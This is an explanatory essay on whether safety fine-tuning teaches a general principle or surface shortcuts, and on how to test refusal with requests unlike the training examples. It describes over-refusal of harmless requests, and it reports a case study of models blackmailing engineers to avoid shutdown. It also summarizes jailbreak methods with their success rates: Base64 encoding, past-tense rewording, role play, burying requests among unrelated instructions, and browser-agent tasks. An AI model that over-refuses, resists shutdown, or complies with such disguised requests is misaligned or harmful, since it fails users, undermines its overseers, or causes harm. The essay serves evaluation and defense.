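# When safety fine-tuning teaches a general principle and when it teaches only the cases

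## What safety fine-tuning teaches, and why the same examples allow several lessons

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers try to make a language model refuse harmful requests, answer honestly or follow a set of stated values. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge, including much about what people consider harmful. Developers can supply only a finite number of examples of good conduct, so people will use the model in situations that no example covers. Its behaviour there depends on what it learned from the examples. It may have learned a general disposition, a tendency that governs its behaviour in unfamiliar situations for the reason the developers intended. Or it may have learned a surface pattern, a link between some feature of the examples (a word, a format,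 a topic) and a response, which fails when the feature changes.

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses they want, and train the model to reproduce those responses. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. A common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers also train on synthetic articles, memos and stories about the intended values, written like pretraining text rather than chat. This is called document training.

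Much of the research concerns refusals. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) calls refusal training the most common approach to safety. In this training, the model learns to answer plainly illegal instructions with only a short "I'm sorry". Such a model can still fall for a jailbreak, which is a rewording or framing that gets it to comply with a harmful request. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which it complies. The model can also over-refuse, meaning that it declines harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows a model that declines to explain how to blow up a house and then also how to blow up a balloon.

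Developers who want more than refusals often write a constitution, or model spec, which sets out how the model should behave. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a set of lecture notes from the RLHF Book, stresses that this document is an input to training. In the original 2022 method, the model used the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers and to generate preference data. The constitution does not describe how the finished model will behave.

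### Why the examples leave the lesson open

Any finite set of demonstrations fits many different rules, and nothing in the set shows which one was intended. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out in-distribution data, meaning data of the same kind as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differs from the training examples in some respect, and it helps to state which. They retrained vision, medical imaging and language systems, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models scored similarly on in-distribution data but behaved differently on stress tests, which probe for one required behaviour. So two models fine-tuned on the same refusals, with the same score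 on held-out refusals, may have learned different rules.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned to use location. Shape was the intended rule, but location fitted the training pictures just as well. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut.

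Which of the fitting rules a network learns is partly predictable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how reliably a feature indicates the right label from how easily a network can extract it, and reports that networks rely on the easy feature even when a harder one is more reliable. In refusal data, alarming words are easy to detect, and in a carelessly built dataset they are also reliable, because a refusal nearly always follows them.

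*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how developers assemble fine-tuning data, in separate chunks that each target one behaviour. A chunk demonstrates the behaviour but rarely shows where it should stop. In one case found by the paper's automated search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with ordinary PHP code, apparently because the function names contained words like "invoice" and "voucher". That model and GPT-5.1 wrongly refused all 75 prompts that the search returned; for Claude Opus 4.5 the share was 1%. The search was designed to find failures, so these figures do not measure how often an ordinary user would meet one.

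Researchers can also deliberately produce two lessons from one set of demonstrations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a sea-trading world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. They trained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow a fairness charter, and another on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which the crew favored by the charter was always the cheapest. In test cases where charter and price conflicted, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the price copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. An earlier experiment used a liking for cream cheese in the same way, with either affordability or American origin as the reason behind it.

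With ambiguous demonstrations, the model's existing tendencies determined which motive it learned, but a few unambiguous demonstrations were enough to change the result. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 demonstrations, or 2%, with cases that favoured the rival motive, charter-following in the charter copy dropped from 90% to 13%. Asking the model would not have revealed the change, because in ordinary chat the altered copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Most of the conditions rest on a single training run in a simple fictional setting, so I would put more weight on the reversal than on the exact percentages.

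### Four lessons from 500 refusals

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 500 refusals. The prompts are one-line English requests for help with weapons, illegal drugs or hacking, each contains a word like "bomb" or "hack", and each answer is a short apology. A few thousand everyday requests with helpful answers make up the rest of the data, and none of them happens to contain an alarming word. At least four rules fit:

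- Verbatim recall: refuse these 500 prompts.
- A keyword or format shortcut: refuse whatever contains one of the alarming words.
- A narrow rule: refuse help with weapons, drugs and hacking, however the user phrases the request.
- A general disposition: decline to do serious harm, and help otherwise.

The table gives the behaviour that each rule would produce on five new prompts.

| Test prompt | Verbatim recall | Keyword shortcut | Narrow rule | General disposition |
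|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase without the alarming words: "Which household materials would blow a car apart?" | complies | complies | refuses | refuses |
| Harmless question with an alarming word: "Which bath bomb suits dry skin?" | answers | refuses | answers | answers |
| Another language: a training request in Finnish | complies | complies | refuses | refuses |
| New kind of harm: "Write letters that will scare my grandmother into signing over her house." | complies | complies | complies | refuses |
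| Task with tools: while tidying a company's files, the model could finish sooner by deleting records that a court has requested | deletes them | deletes them | deletes them | keeps them |

The bath bomb exposes the keyword shortcut, since only that rule refuses there. The paraphrase and the Finnish request catch recall and the keyword shortcut, but a model with the narrow rule passes them. Only the frightened grandmother and the court records separate the narrow rule from the general disposition. A developer who instead held back 100 more requests of the original kind, the easiest test to build, would catch only verbatim recall, because a model with any of the other three rules would score perfectly.

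Real models don't fit the columns neatly. The Finnish row assumes that the model's notion of "weapons" spans languages, but a narrow rule might not carry over from one language to another. The last two rows look alike in the table, but a model may behave differently in them. It can decline harmful requests in chat quite reliably and still act badly when the harm is a step in its own task. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case study in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

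Kim and Kim tested directly whether models learn to refuse based on a keyword. They paired 256 harmful training prompts with answers that explained the danger without a stock refusal phrase. They then made five variants of this data, each adding the phrase only to answers whose prompts contained one chosen word, which affected about 51 answers per variant. They asked each resulting model 50 harmless questions per word. In the variant that targeted "shoot", compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, while the other four variants changed it by at most two points. The evidence for "money" is weaker. Compliance with harmless "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% in the variant that targeted the word, but it also fell to 42% in all the others, so only six points, or three questions, can be attributed to the keyword. Still, for each of the five words, compliance with the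 harmless questions was lowest in the variant that targeted that word, as a keyword shortcut would produce.

When people say that a model has "memorized" its safety training as a set of cases, they usually mean that it learned a rule that stays close to the examples, rather than that it recalls them verbatim. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with only 800 illegal instructions, and it handled plain illegal requests from other datasets well, which it could not have done by recall alone. It did badly on jailbreaks, though even there repeated sampling often produced a safe answer.

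New cases differ from the training examples by different amounts and in different respects. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. If the training examples have three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between them, and a six-tined fork falls outside their range only in its number of tines. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, falls outside in several respects. The essay distinguishes between widening a training set with new kinds of decision and widening it with new contexts in which decisions arise. In the table, the letters to the grandmother call for a new kind of decision, the Finnish request puts an old kind of decision in a new context, and the court records involve both a new kind of decision and a new context.

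### A bound on the error outside the training data

Learning theory has an inequality that helps to keep these possibilities in order. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved it in 2006 for classifiers that learn in one domain and work in another, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user's mail. Wang and colleagues apply it informally to refusal training:

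$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + d(\text{train}, \text{test}) + \lambda$$

Error here can mean the attack success rate. Training error is the failure rate on requests like those in the training set, and more examples of the same kind usually lower it.

The middle term, *d*, is the divergence between training and test data as the model represents them internally. One way to estimate it is to train a second classifier to tell the two sets of representations apart. The divergence ranges from 0, if the best such classifier does no better than chance, to 2, if it never errs. Wang and colleagues plotted the internal representations of their refusal-trained model and found that plain illegal requests were well separated from harmless ones, while jailbreaks were mixed in with the harmless ones. The plot shows only a few layers in two dimensions and doesn't measure *d*, but it is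 consistent with the failures. Training data that might reduce *d* includes requests in the languages, formats and tool settings of real use, and perhaps answers that require the model to work out a request's purpose.

The last term, *λ*, is the combined error, on both domains, of the best single rule available to the model. If the training examples show refusals to every question about drug doses, but the finished model is meant to serve nurses, no single rule fits both, and more refusals will not help. The developer has to change the answers or add context, such as a note that the user is a nurse, so that one rule can cover both cases. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation can fail for this reason even when the divergence is zero. Reducing the divergence can also raise *λ*. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a network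 whose training had brought the two domains' representations closer together. Its best achievable joint error was much higher than that of an ordinary pretrained network. Similarly, a model that represented bath bombs and pipe bombs identically could not answer questions about one while refusing the same questions about the other.

A later version of the theorem, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), ties the bound to underspecification by defining divergence through pairs of rules. The divergence term is large when two rules available to the model agree on the training data and disagree on the test data. The keyword shortcut and the general disposition agree on all the invented training data and disagree on all five test prompts, so the term takes its largest value, 1. Training error is 0, and so is *λ*, because the general disposition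 gets everything right on both sets. The theorem therefore bounds test error at 100%. This bound is correct but useless as a forecast, because it allows for both a model with the disposition, which would make no errors, and a model with the shortcut, which would get every test prompt wrong.

If a tenth of the training data consists of cases on which the two rules disagree, the bound improves only from 100% to 90%. Yet the keyword shortcut no longer fits the training data, and the sea-trading experiment suggests that far fewer such cases can change which rule a model learns. A developer can therefore use the bound to choose what kind of data to add, but it is a poor guide to how much is needed.

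The original experiments showed the same pattern. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label parts of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three ways of representing the words. Raw features fitted the training text almost perfectly but gave a divergence of 1.796, and the error on the abstracts was 25.3%. Random projections lowered the divergence to 0.223 but fitted the training text poorly, and the error rose to 56.1%. A method that kept both the divergence and the training error low had the smallest error on the abstracts, 21.6%. Consistent with the theory, low divergence was not enough to produce low error. But the divergence for the raw features was higher than any possible error rate, even though the program labelled about three in four words correctly.

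The theorem is also unlikely to yield numbers for a language model because it concerns yes-or-no classification with a limited class of rules. It assumes that test cases are random draws from a fixed distribution, but people who write jailbreaks keep changing them until one works. Estimating *λ* would also require labelled examples from situations the developer has not foreseen.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how strongly fine-tuned models showed a trait, such as sycophancy or a habit of unsafe advice, inside and outside the domain of the training data. After a standard rescaling (the probit transform), the two rates had a consistent linear relationship across model families and training settings, as long as fine-tuning updated the whole model. Adjusting the training settings or adding regularization therefore generally could not limit a trait's spread without also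 weakening what the model learned in the training domain.

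## Testing refusal on requests unlike the training examples

Developers cannot use the bound from learning theory to predict how a safety-trained model will behave on unfamiliar requests, so they have to test it. Most published tests use jailbreaks and report an attack success rate. That rate means little unless the reader also knows what the training data contained, how many tries the attacker had, and how often the same model refuses harmless requests.

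### Listing what the training data contains

A request is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set, so a test starts with a description of that set. The developer lists the languages, formats, tools, kinds of harm and families of attack that appear in it. A family is a group of attacks that use the same trick, such as role play, encoding or a false claim of authority.

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 80,426 training examples, made up of 12,412 plain harmful requests, 16,179 plain harmless ones, 22,763 harmful requests in disguise, and 29,072 harmless requests that imitate the form of a jailbreak. The paper also breaks down the disguised requests by method, including 3,359 harmful ones from PAIR, in which an attacking language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. A test with PAIR would show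 how a model trained on this set handles new requests in a familiar disguise, but not how it handles an unfamiliar disguise.

Outsiders seldom have such a list for commercial models, so they are making an educated guess when they call an attack on one out-of-distribution. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) acknowledge in *Jailbroken* that they could therefore confirm their account of failures in GPT-4 and Claude only indirectly.

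### Building test sets at increasing distance

The developer then writes several test sets, each further from the training data than the last. If the sets use the same underlying requests and change one thing at a time, the developer can trace a failure to that change. For the 500 refusals in the earlier example, the sets might contain new requests of the same kind, then rewordings of those requests, then translations or encodings, and finally versions for a model with tools. New kinds of harm need a separate set because they change the underlying request.

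A model may also fail to comply because it does not understand the request. Wei and colleagues sent models requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of them, but it could not read the encoding, and 91% of its answers were unclear. Each harmful set therefore needs some harmless requests in the same form, to show that the model can handle that form. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) made a similar check on models that operate a web browser. Each had to complete ten harmless tasks first, and the researchers dropped one popular browser framework because it failed some of them.

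Developers should keep at least one whole family of attack out of the training data and use it for testing. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The role-play attack that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded there with 75% of 32 harmful requests. It succeeded with none of them on Claude, which refused even a harmless request in the same role-play prompt. But Claude complied with 47% of the harmful requests when they were buried among unrelated instructions, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32. A developer who had split a set of role-play prompts at random between training and testing would have seen a perfect score despite these failures.

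### Adding harmless lookalikes

A model that refused everything would pass all of these tests. To catch such a model, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, in ten types of 25. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in video games, the definitions of alarming words, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. To catch a model that answers everything, *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful questions that differ from the harmless ones by as few words as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

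Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 22% in part. It refused outright 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in a safe context, often after recognising that the context was a game. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words, which is the same thing as the keyword shortcut. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 questions, but 13 of those 16 concerned fictional characters' private details. That looks more like a rule about personal data applied regardless of whose data it is.

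XSTest has been public since 2023, and its questions test for the shortcuts its creators expected, so a developer should also write harmless prompts that resemble the refused requests in its own training set. If the new data contains refusals of role play, the test should include harmless role play. The developer should then report the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate together, because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse.

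### A worked example

Suppose the developer with the 500 refusals adds 300 refusals of role-play attacks and wants to know whether the new model is better. Both models answer the same five sets of 100 prompts, once per prompt. The numbers below are invented, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Test set | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| New plain requests about weapons, drugs and hacking (ASR) | 2% (1–7) | 0% (0–4) |
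| New requests in role play (ASR) | 40% (31–50) | 8% (4–15) |
| Requests in Finnish, absent from training (ASR) | 30% (22–40) | 27% (19–36) |
| Requests to a model with tools, absent from training (ASR) | 55% (45–64) | 53% (43–62) |
| Harmless lookalikes (share refused) | 12% (7–20) | 30% (22–40) |

The new model resists role play much better, but role play is now in its training data. It shows no clear improvement in Finnish or with tools. It also over-refuses more, rejecting 18 percentage points more of the harmless lookalikes, with an interval of about 7 to 29 points.

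A rough interval for a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ prompts is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 30 successes in 100, this gives 30% plus or minus 9 points. The formula fails near zero, where it would show no uncertainty for 0 successes in 100, so the table uses Wilson's method, which handles small rates better. Even 0 successes in 100 is compatible with a true ASR of nearly 4%. A sample of 100 prompts is also far too small to distinguish 30% from 27%. If each model got its own random prompts, the developer would need about 3,500 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

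Because both models answered the same prompts, the developer can also count the answers that changed. Suppose that eight of the Finnish requests went from compliance to refusal and five went the other way. If the new data made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. A split at least this uneven would then occur 58% of the time, so it is no evidence of improvement.

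These calculations treat the 100 prompts as independent. If the developer wrote ten versions of each of ten requests, the versions of one request would tend to succeed or fail together, and the uncertainty could be almost as large as with ten independent prompts.

### Disguised requests

Wei and colleagues proposed what became a standard explanation for failures outside the training data. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow instructions in forms for which it never learned to refuse. They call this mismatched generalization. (They attribute other jailbreaks to competing objectives, where an attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe.)

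Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the 32 harmful requests in plain text, and with 34% when the request was in Base64 and the attacker also asked for the answer in Base64. For Claude v1.3, the rates were 0% and 38%. When only the request was encoded, the rates were 9% for GPT-4 and 0% for Claude v1.3, so unfamiliar input alone does not explain most of the effect. The attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo only because the model could not read Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because safety training has to cover each new ability.

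Combinations of tricks worked best, with a success rate of 94% on GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found the same tendency in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, though its rates are based on only seven categories of harm.

Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get a model to comply. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the requests after a single rewording. When the attacker had 20 tries per request, 88% of the requests succeeded at least once. GPT-4 judged these results. With 20 tries, the success rate was 65% when Llama 3 70B was the judge and 73% with a simple rule-based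 judge, so the choice of judge mattered more than the sampling error on 100 prompts.

With 20 tries and GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate was 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama 3 8B. R2D2, a model trained specifically against attacks that append optimised strings of characters, reached 98%. OpenAI's early reasoning models did little better than GPT-4o, at 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, although many of their answers were too vague to help an attacker much.

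The attack worked least well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain telling words that are enough to trigger a refusal. Questions about the past worked better than questions about the future, which succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perhaps the training data contained more harmful requests about the future. But questions about history are often harmless, and a model with a sound general disposition would answer many of them. Some of the attacks may therefore have succeeded because the model reasonably treated the question as harmless but answered in too much detail.

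Success rates for a specific attack also go out of date. In the same study, optimised strings from an earlier paper worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Developers learn of an attack and train against it, so the 2024 rates for past-tense questions are weak evidence about current models.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They kept the refusals fixed and varied the amount of ordinary conversation in the training data. Before this fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 74%, and the model refused 3% of harmless requests on matching topics.

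| Refusals as a share of the training mix | ASR, past tense | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix also worked on new requests disguised in the same way, which supports the idea that gaps in the training examples caused the failure. Some of the rows with an ASR near zero have worse results than others in the last column. Harmless questions about history would have been an even better check, because this training was most likely to damage the model's answers to them.

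Training on plain refusals can also help against attacks absent from the training data. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. On Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 51% under PAIR and from 49% to 6% under a persuasion attack. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained, it fell from 44% to 37% and from 19% to 9%, respectively. But both models also refused many more of the harmless XSTest questions. The training may have taught them something about harm, or may only have made them more likely to refuse anything that looked doubtful. Testing them on harmless requests that use the same persuasion techniques would help distinguish these explanations.

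Jailbreaks may succeed because safety training covers too few kinds of input, but this is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hypothesis prominent and says the reasons particular jailbreaks succeed are insufficiently understood. Outsiders can rarely compare a successful attack with the training data, and without that comparison they can count almost any success as support for the hypothesis. Experiments that add the missing data and measure the change, like the past-tense repair, provide better evidence.

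### Other languages

One of the first ways researchers disguised harmful requests was to translate them into another language. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) reviews earlier studies in which safeguards against harmful instructions transferred poorly to low-resource languages, which have little training text. One of these studies found limited transfer even to Chinese.

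Li and colleagues' own experiment had the opposite result on a different task. They used DPO to train models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They then gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages, drew 25 short continuations of each, and measured the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. That share fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B, which was pretrained mostly on English. They think the larger models improved less because training updated less than 2% of those models' parameters.

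Transfer was strongest where the model represented sentences and their translations most similarly. For mGPT, it was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues also found internal units that respond to toxic text in many languages and make the model more likely to produce toxic words in all of them. Training in English made these units less active, which explains how the effect could transfer to languages absent from the training data.

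The two sets of results are compatible. A model can avoid a toxic continuation by making certain words less likely in any context. To refuse a harmful request, it must recognise the request as harmful and then switch to a different kind of answer, and either step could fail in a language it handles poorly. A developer therefore cannot treat less toxic Hindi output as evidence that the model will refuse harmful requests in Hindi. The continuations in the experiment also became somewhat less fluent.

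### From chat to tools

A model that can use tools can do harm through its actions, regardless of what it writes. Kumar and colleagues collected 100 harmful chatbot requests and adapted each for a model that operates a browser, usually with small changes. For example, a chat request for a deceptive email became a browser task to write the email and send it to a given address. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the chat requests and attempted 74% of the browser tasks. The gap was much smaller for some other models. Claude 3 Opus complied with 2% of the chat requests and attempted 11% of the browser tasks, and the rates for Llama 3.1 405B were 2% and 10%.

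A browser agent's prompt contains page contents and a record of earlier actions, and this added length may weaken refusals. Kumar and colleagues tested this by placing a web page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before the chat requests. GPT-4o complied with 8% of the requests, so length alone did not weaken its refusals. In some runs, a model wrote that it could not help but then carried out the task.

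Other agents show a similar drop in refusals. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a study in which turning a model into a coding agent multiplied the success rate of attacks on it by 1.6 on average. It also cites a web agent that did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model refused in chat.

Two papers from October 2026 measure the gap more carefully. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools, and defined 20 forbidden actions that a program could detect, such as a request for protected patient data. Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

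$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{all requests refused in chat}}$$

A model that rarely refuses in chat therefore cannot inflate the result. On 384 harmful requests per model, the divergence was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. The confidence intervals account for groups of related prompts and extend at most nine percentage points either way. Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

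The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so their wording changed along with the setting. A model that refuses a request only some of the time would show a gap even if tools had no effect. Repeating the chat test with reworded requests would show how much of the gap arises this way. Other results suggest the setting itself matters. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level, 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

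*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examined a narrower decision, whether to fetch a web page. It tested seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, giving them a tool that fetches a page and a relevant address. The models called the tool for 95–100% of harmless requests to summarise the page and 8–90% of requests to use it for something harmful. Three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, called it for 93–99% of harmless requests and 21–44% of harmful ones. Both groups therefore distinguished harmful from harmless requests when deciding whether to act, but often unreliably. When the open models made a harmful call, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time.

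Fetching a page does no damage in itself, so Nawal and colleagues also judged the final answers. Counting only tool calls would have understated how often Mistral 7B responded harmfully. It made a call on just 8% of the harmful requests, but it answered many of the others from its own knowledge, and 67% of all its responses were harmful.

Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned models to refuse in plain text, using training examples without tools. In the three cases where the model still used the tool for harmless requests, it made fewer harmful calls, though some remained. This is direct evidence that refusal training in chat can carry over to actions. However, there was one training run per case, and the researchers had to exclude the cases where the model had largely stopped using the tool. Adding tool definitions to the refusal data is a more direct remedy, and is part of choosing which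 cases to include.

### Choosing the best of many samples

A refusal-trained model may comply with a jailbreak because it cannot recognise the harm, or because it can but fails to use that ability. In the second case, the developer needs a better way to get the model to use the ability, and more examples of harm may add little. Wang and colleagues tried to find out which explanation was correct.

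The researchers started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before Meta's safety training, so that they controlled all of its refusal training. They trained one version on 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless instructions, and another on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless ones. GPT-4o wrote the training answers. The in-distribution test had 200 plain harmful requests. The four out-of-distribution tests used 200 prompts built from popular jailbreak templates, 200 prompts that tell the model it is communicating in cipher, 100 past-tense questions and 50 persuasion attacks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the models' answers.

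The researchers first used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. They then sampled up to 128 varied answers to each prompt and kept the best, so an attack counted as successful only if every answer was unsafe. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the fully fine-tuned 8B models.

| Test | 800 harmful instructions, greedy | 5,000, greedy | 5,000, best of 8 | 5,000, best of 64 |
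|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |

With greedy decoding, the ASR for the larger dataset was lower on plain requests and past-tense questions but higher on the other three attacks. Only the increase for jailbreak templates is clearly larger than the sampling error, and each figure comes from one trained model. Wang and colleagues report that with the best of 128 samples, the ASR on the four attacks fell by 60% on average. This must be a relative drop, since the greedy rates averaged only about 60%. The ASR on the templates and the cipher attack ended below 10%.

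Wang and colleagues infer that the model has enough knowledge about safety and that refusal training fails to bring it out consistently. The sampling results alone don't support this, because the best of many samples flatters any model that sometimes refuses. If a model gives a safe answer with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that all $N$ samples are unsafe is

$$(1-p)^N$$

A model that refuses one answer in fifty at random, whatever the request, has an ASR of 98% on single samples. If only the safest of 128 samples is scored, its ASR falls to $0.98^{128}$, or 7.5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked, since an attacker needs only one success. If a model gives safe answers half the time, scoring the safest of 20 samples makes it look almost perfectly safe, even though an attacker with 20 tries will almost always succeed.

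The results rule out the simplest version of random refusal, in which every persuasion prompt has the same chance of a safe answer. In that case, an ASR of 64% with 8 samples would imply $0.64^8$, or about 3%, with 64 samples, but the measured rate was 32%. Safe answers were therefore much more likely for some prompts than for others. For a third of the persuasion prompts and a fifth of the past-tense questions, none of the 64 samples was safe, so the chance of a safe answer on any one try was probably below 5%. There is little sign that the model has unused knowledge of how to answer those prompts safely.

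One would also need to know whether the model refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones disguised the same way. If it refused 10% of single samples for harmful requests in a jailbreak template and 1% for harmless requests in the same template, that would be good evidence that it detects the harm, even though it usually complies. Equal rates would suggest that the template only makes its behavior erratic. Single samples at the same temperature (the setting that controls how varied the answers are) would also separate the effect of choosing the best answer from the effect of random sampling. A version trained only on the harmless instructions would show how many safe answers result even partly from refusal training. Some answers classified as safe may be confused or off-topic rather than deliberate refusals, because the classifier checks only for harmful content.

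Wang and colleagues have other evidence for their view. When they trained the model on answers that included reasoning, using the same harmful instructions, it resisted the attacks much better with greedy decoding, so it was capable of the right behaviour. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, and some of the knowledge may have come from GPT-4o.

Their plots of the model's internal representations suggest the opposite, if anything, because jailbreaks lay among the harmless requests and a model cannot treat differently what it represents alike. But a two-dimensional plot can omit a difference that the model uses. In two models whose training acted directly on these representations, every attack was separate from the harmless requests, and the ASR was at most 4%. However, both models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training. Before the extra training, its ASR was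 2% on the templates, 0% on the cipher attack, 21% on past-tense questions and 32% on persuasion. These rates are far below those after training on 5,000 plain refusals, so tests of a model with only plain refusal training can greatly overestimate how often a model with a developer's full safety training would fail.

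## How many safety examples are enough

A data-efficiency curve plots a model's score on a test against the number of examples in its training set. The score typically improves quickly and then levels off, at which point a developer can stop collecting data. But the curve differs from test to test. In the refusal training by Wang, Qin and colleagues, for example, the larger dataset gave a lower attack success rate on plain requests but a higher one on jailbreak templates. A developer therefore needs separate curves for at least familiar harmful requests, attacks absent from the training data, and harmless lookalikes. The curve for familiar harmful requests usually levels off after a few hundred examples. Scores on harmless lookalikes can get steadily worse while the other two improve.

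### LIMA and Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

Much of the optimism about small datasets goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human raters judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to answers from the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

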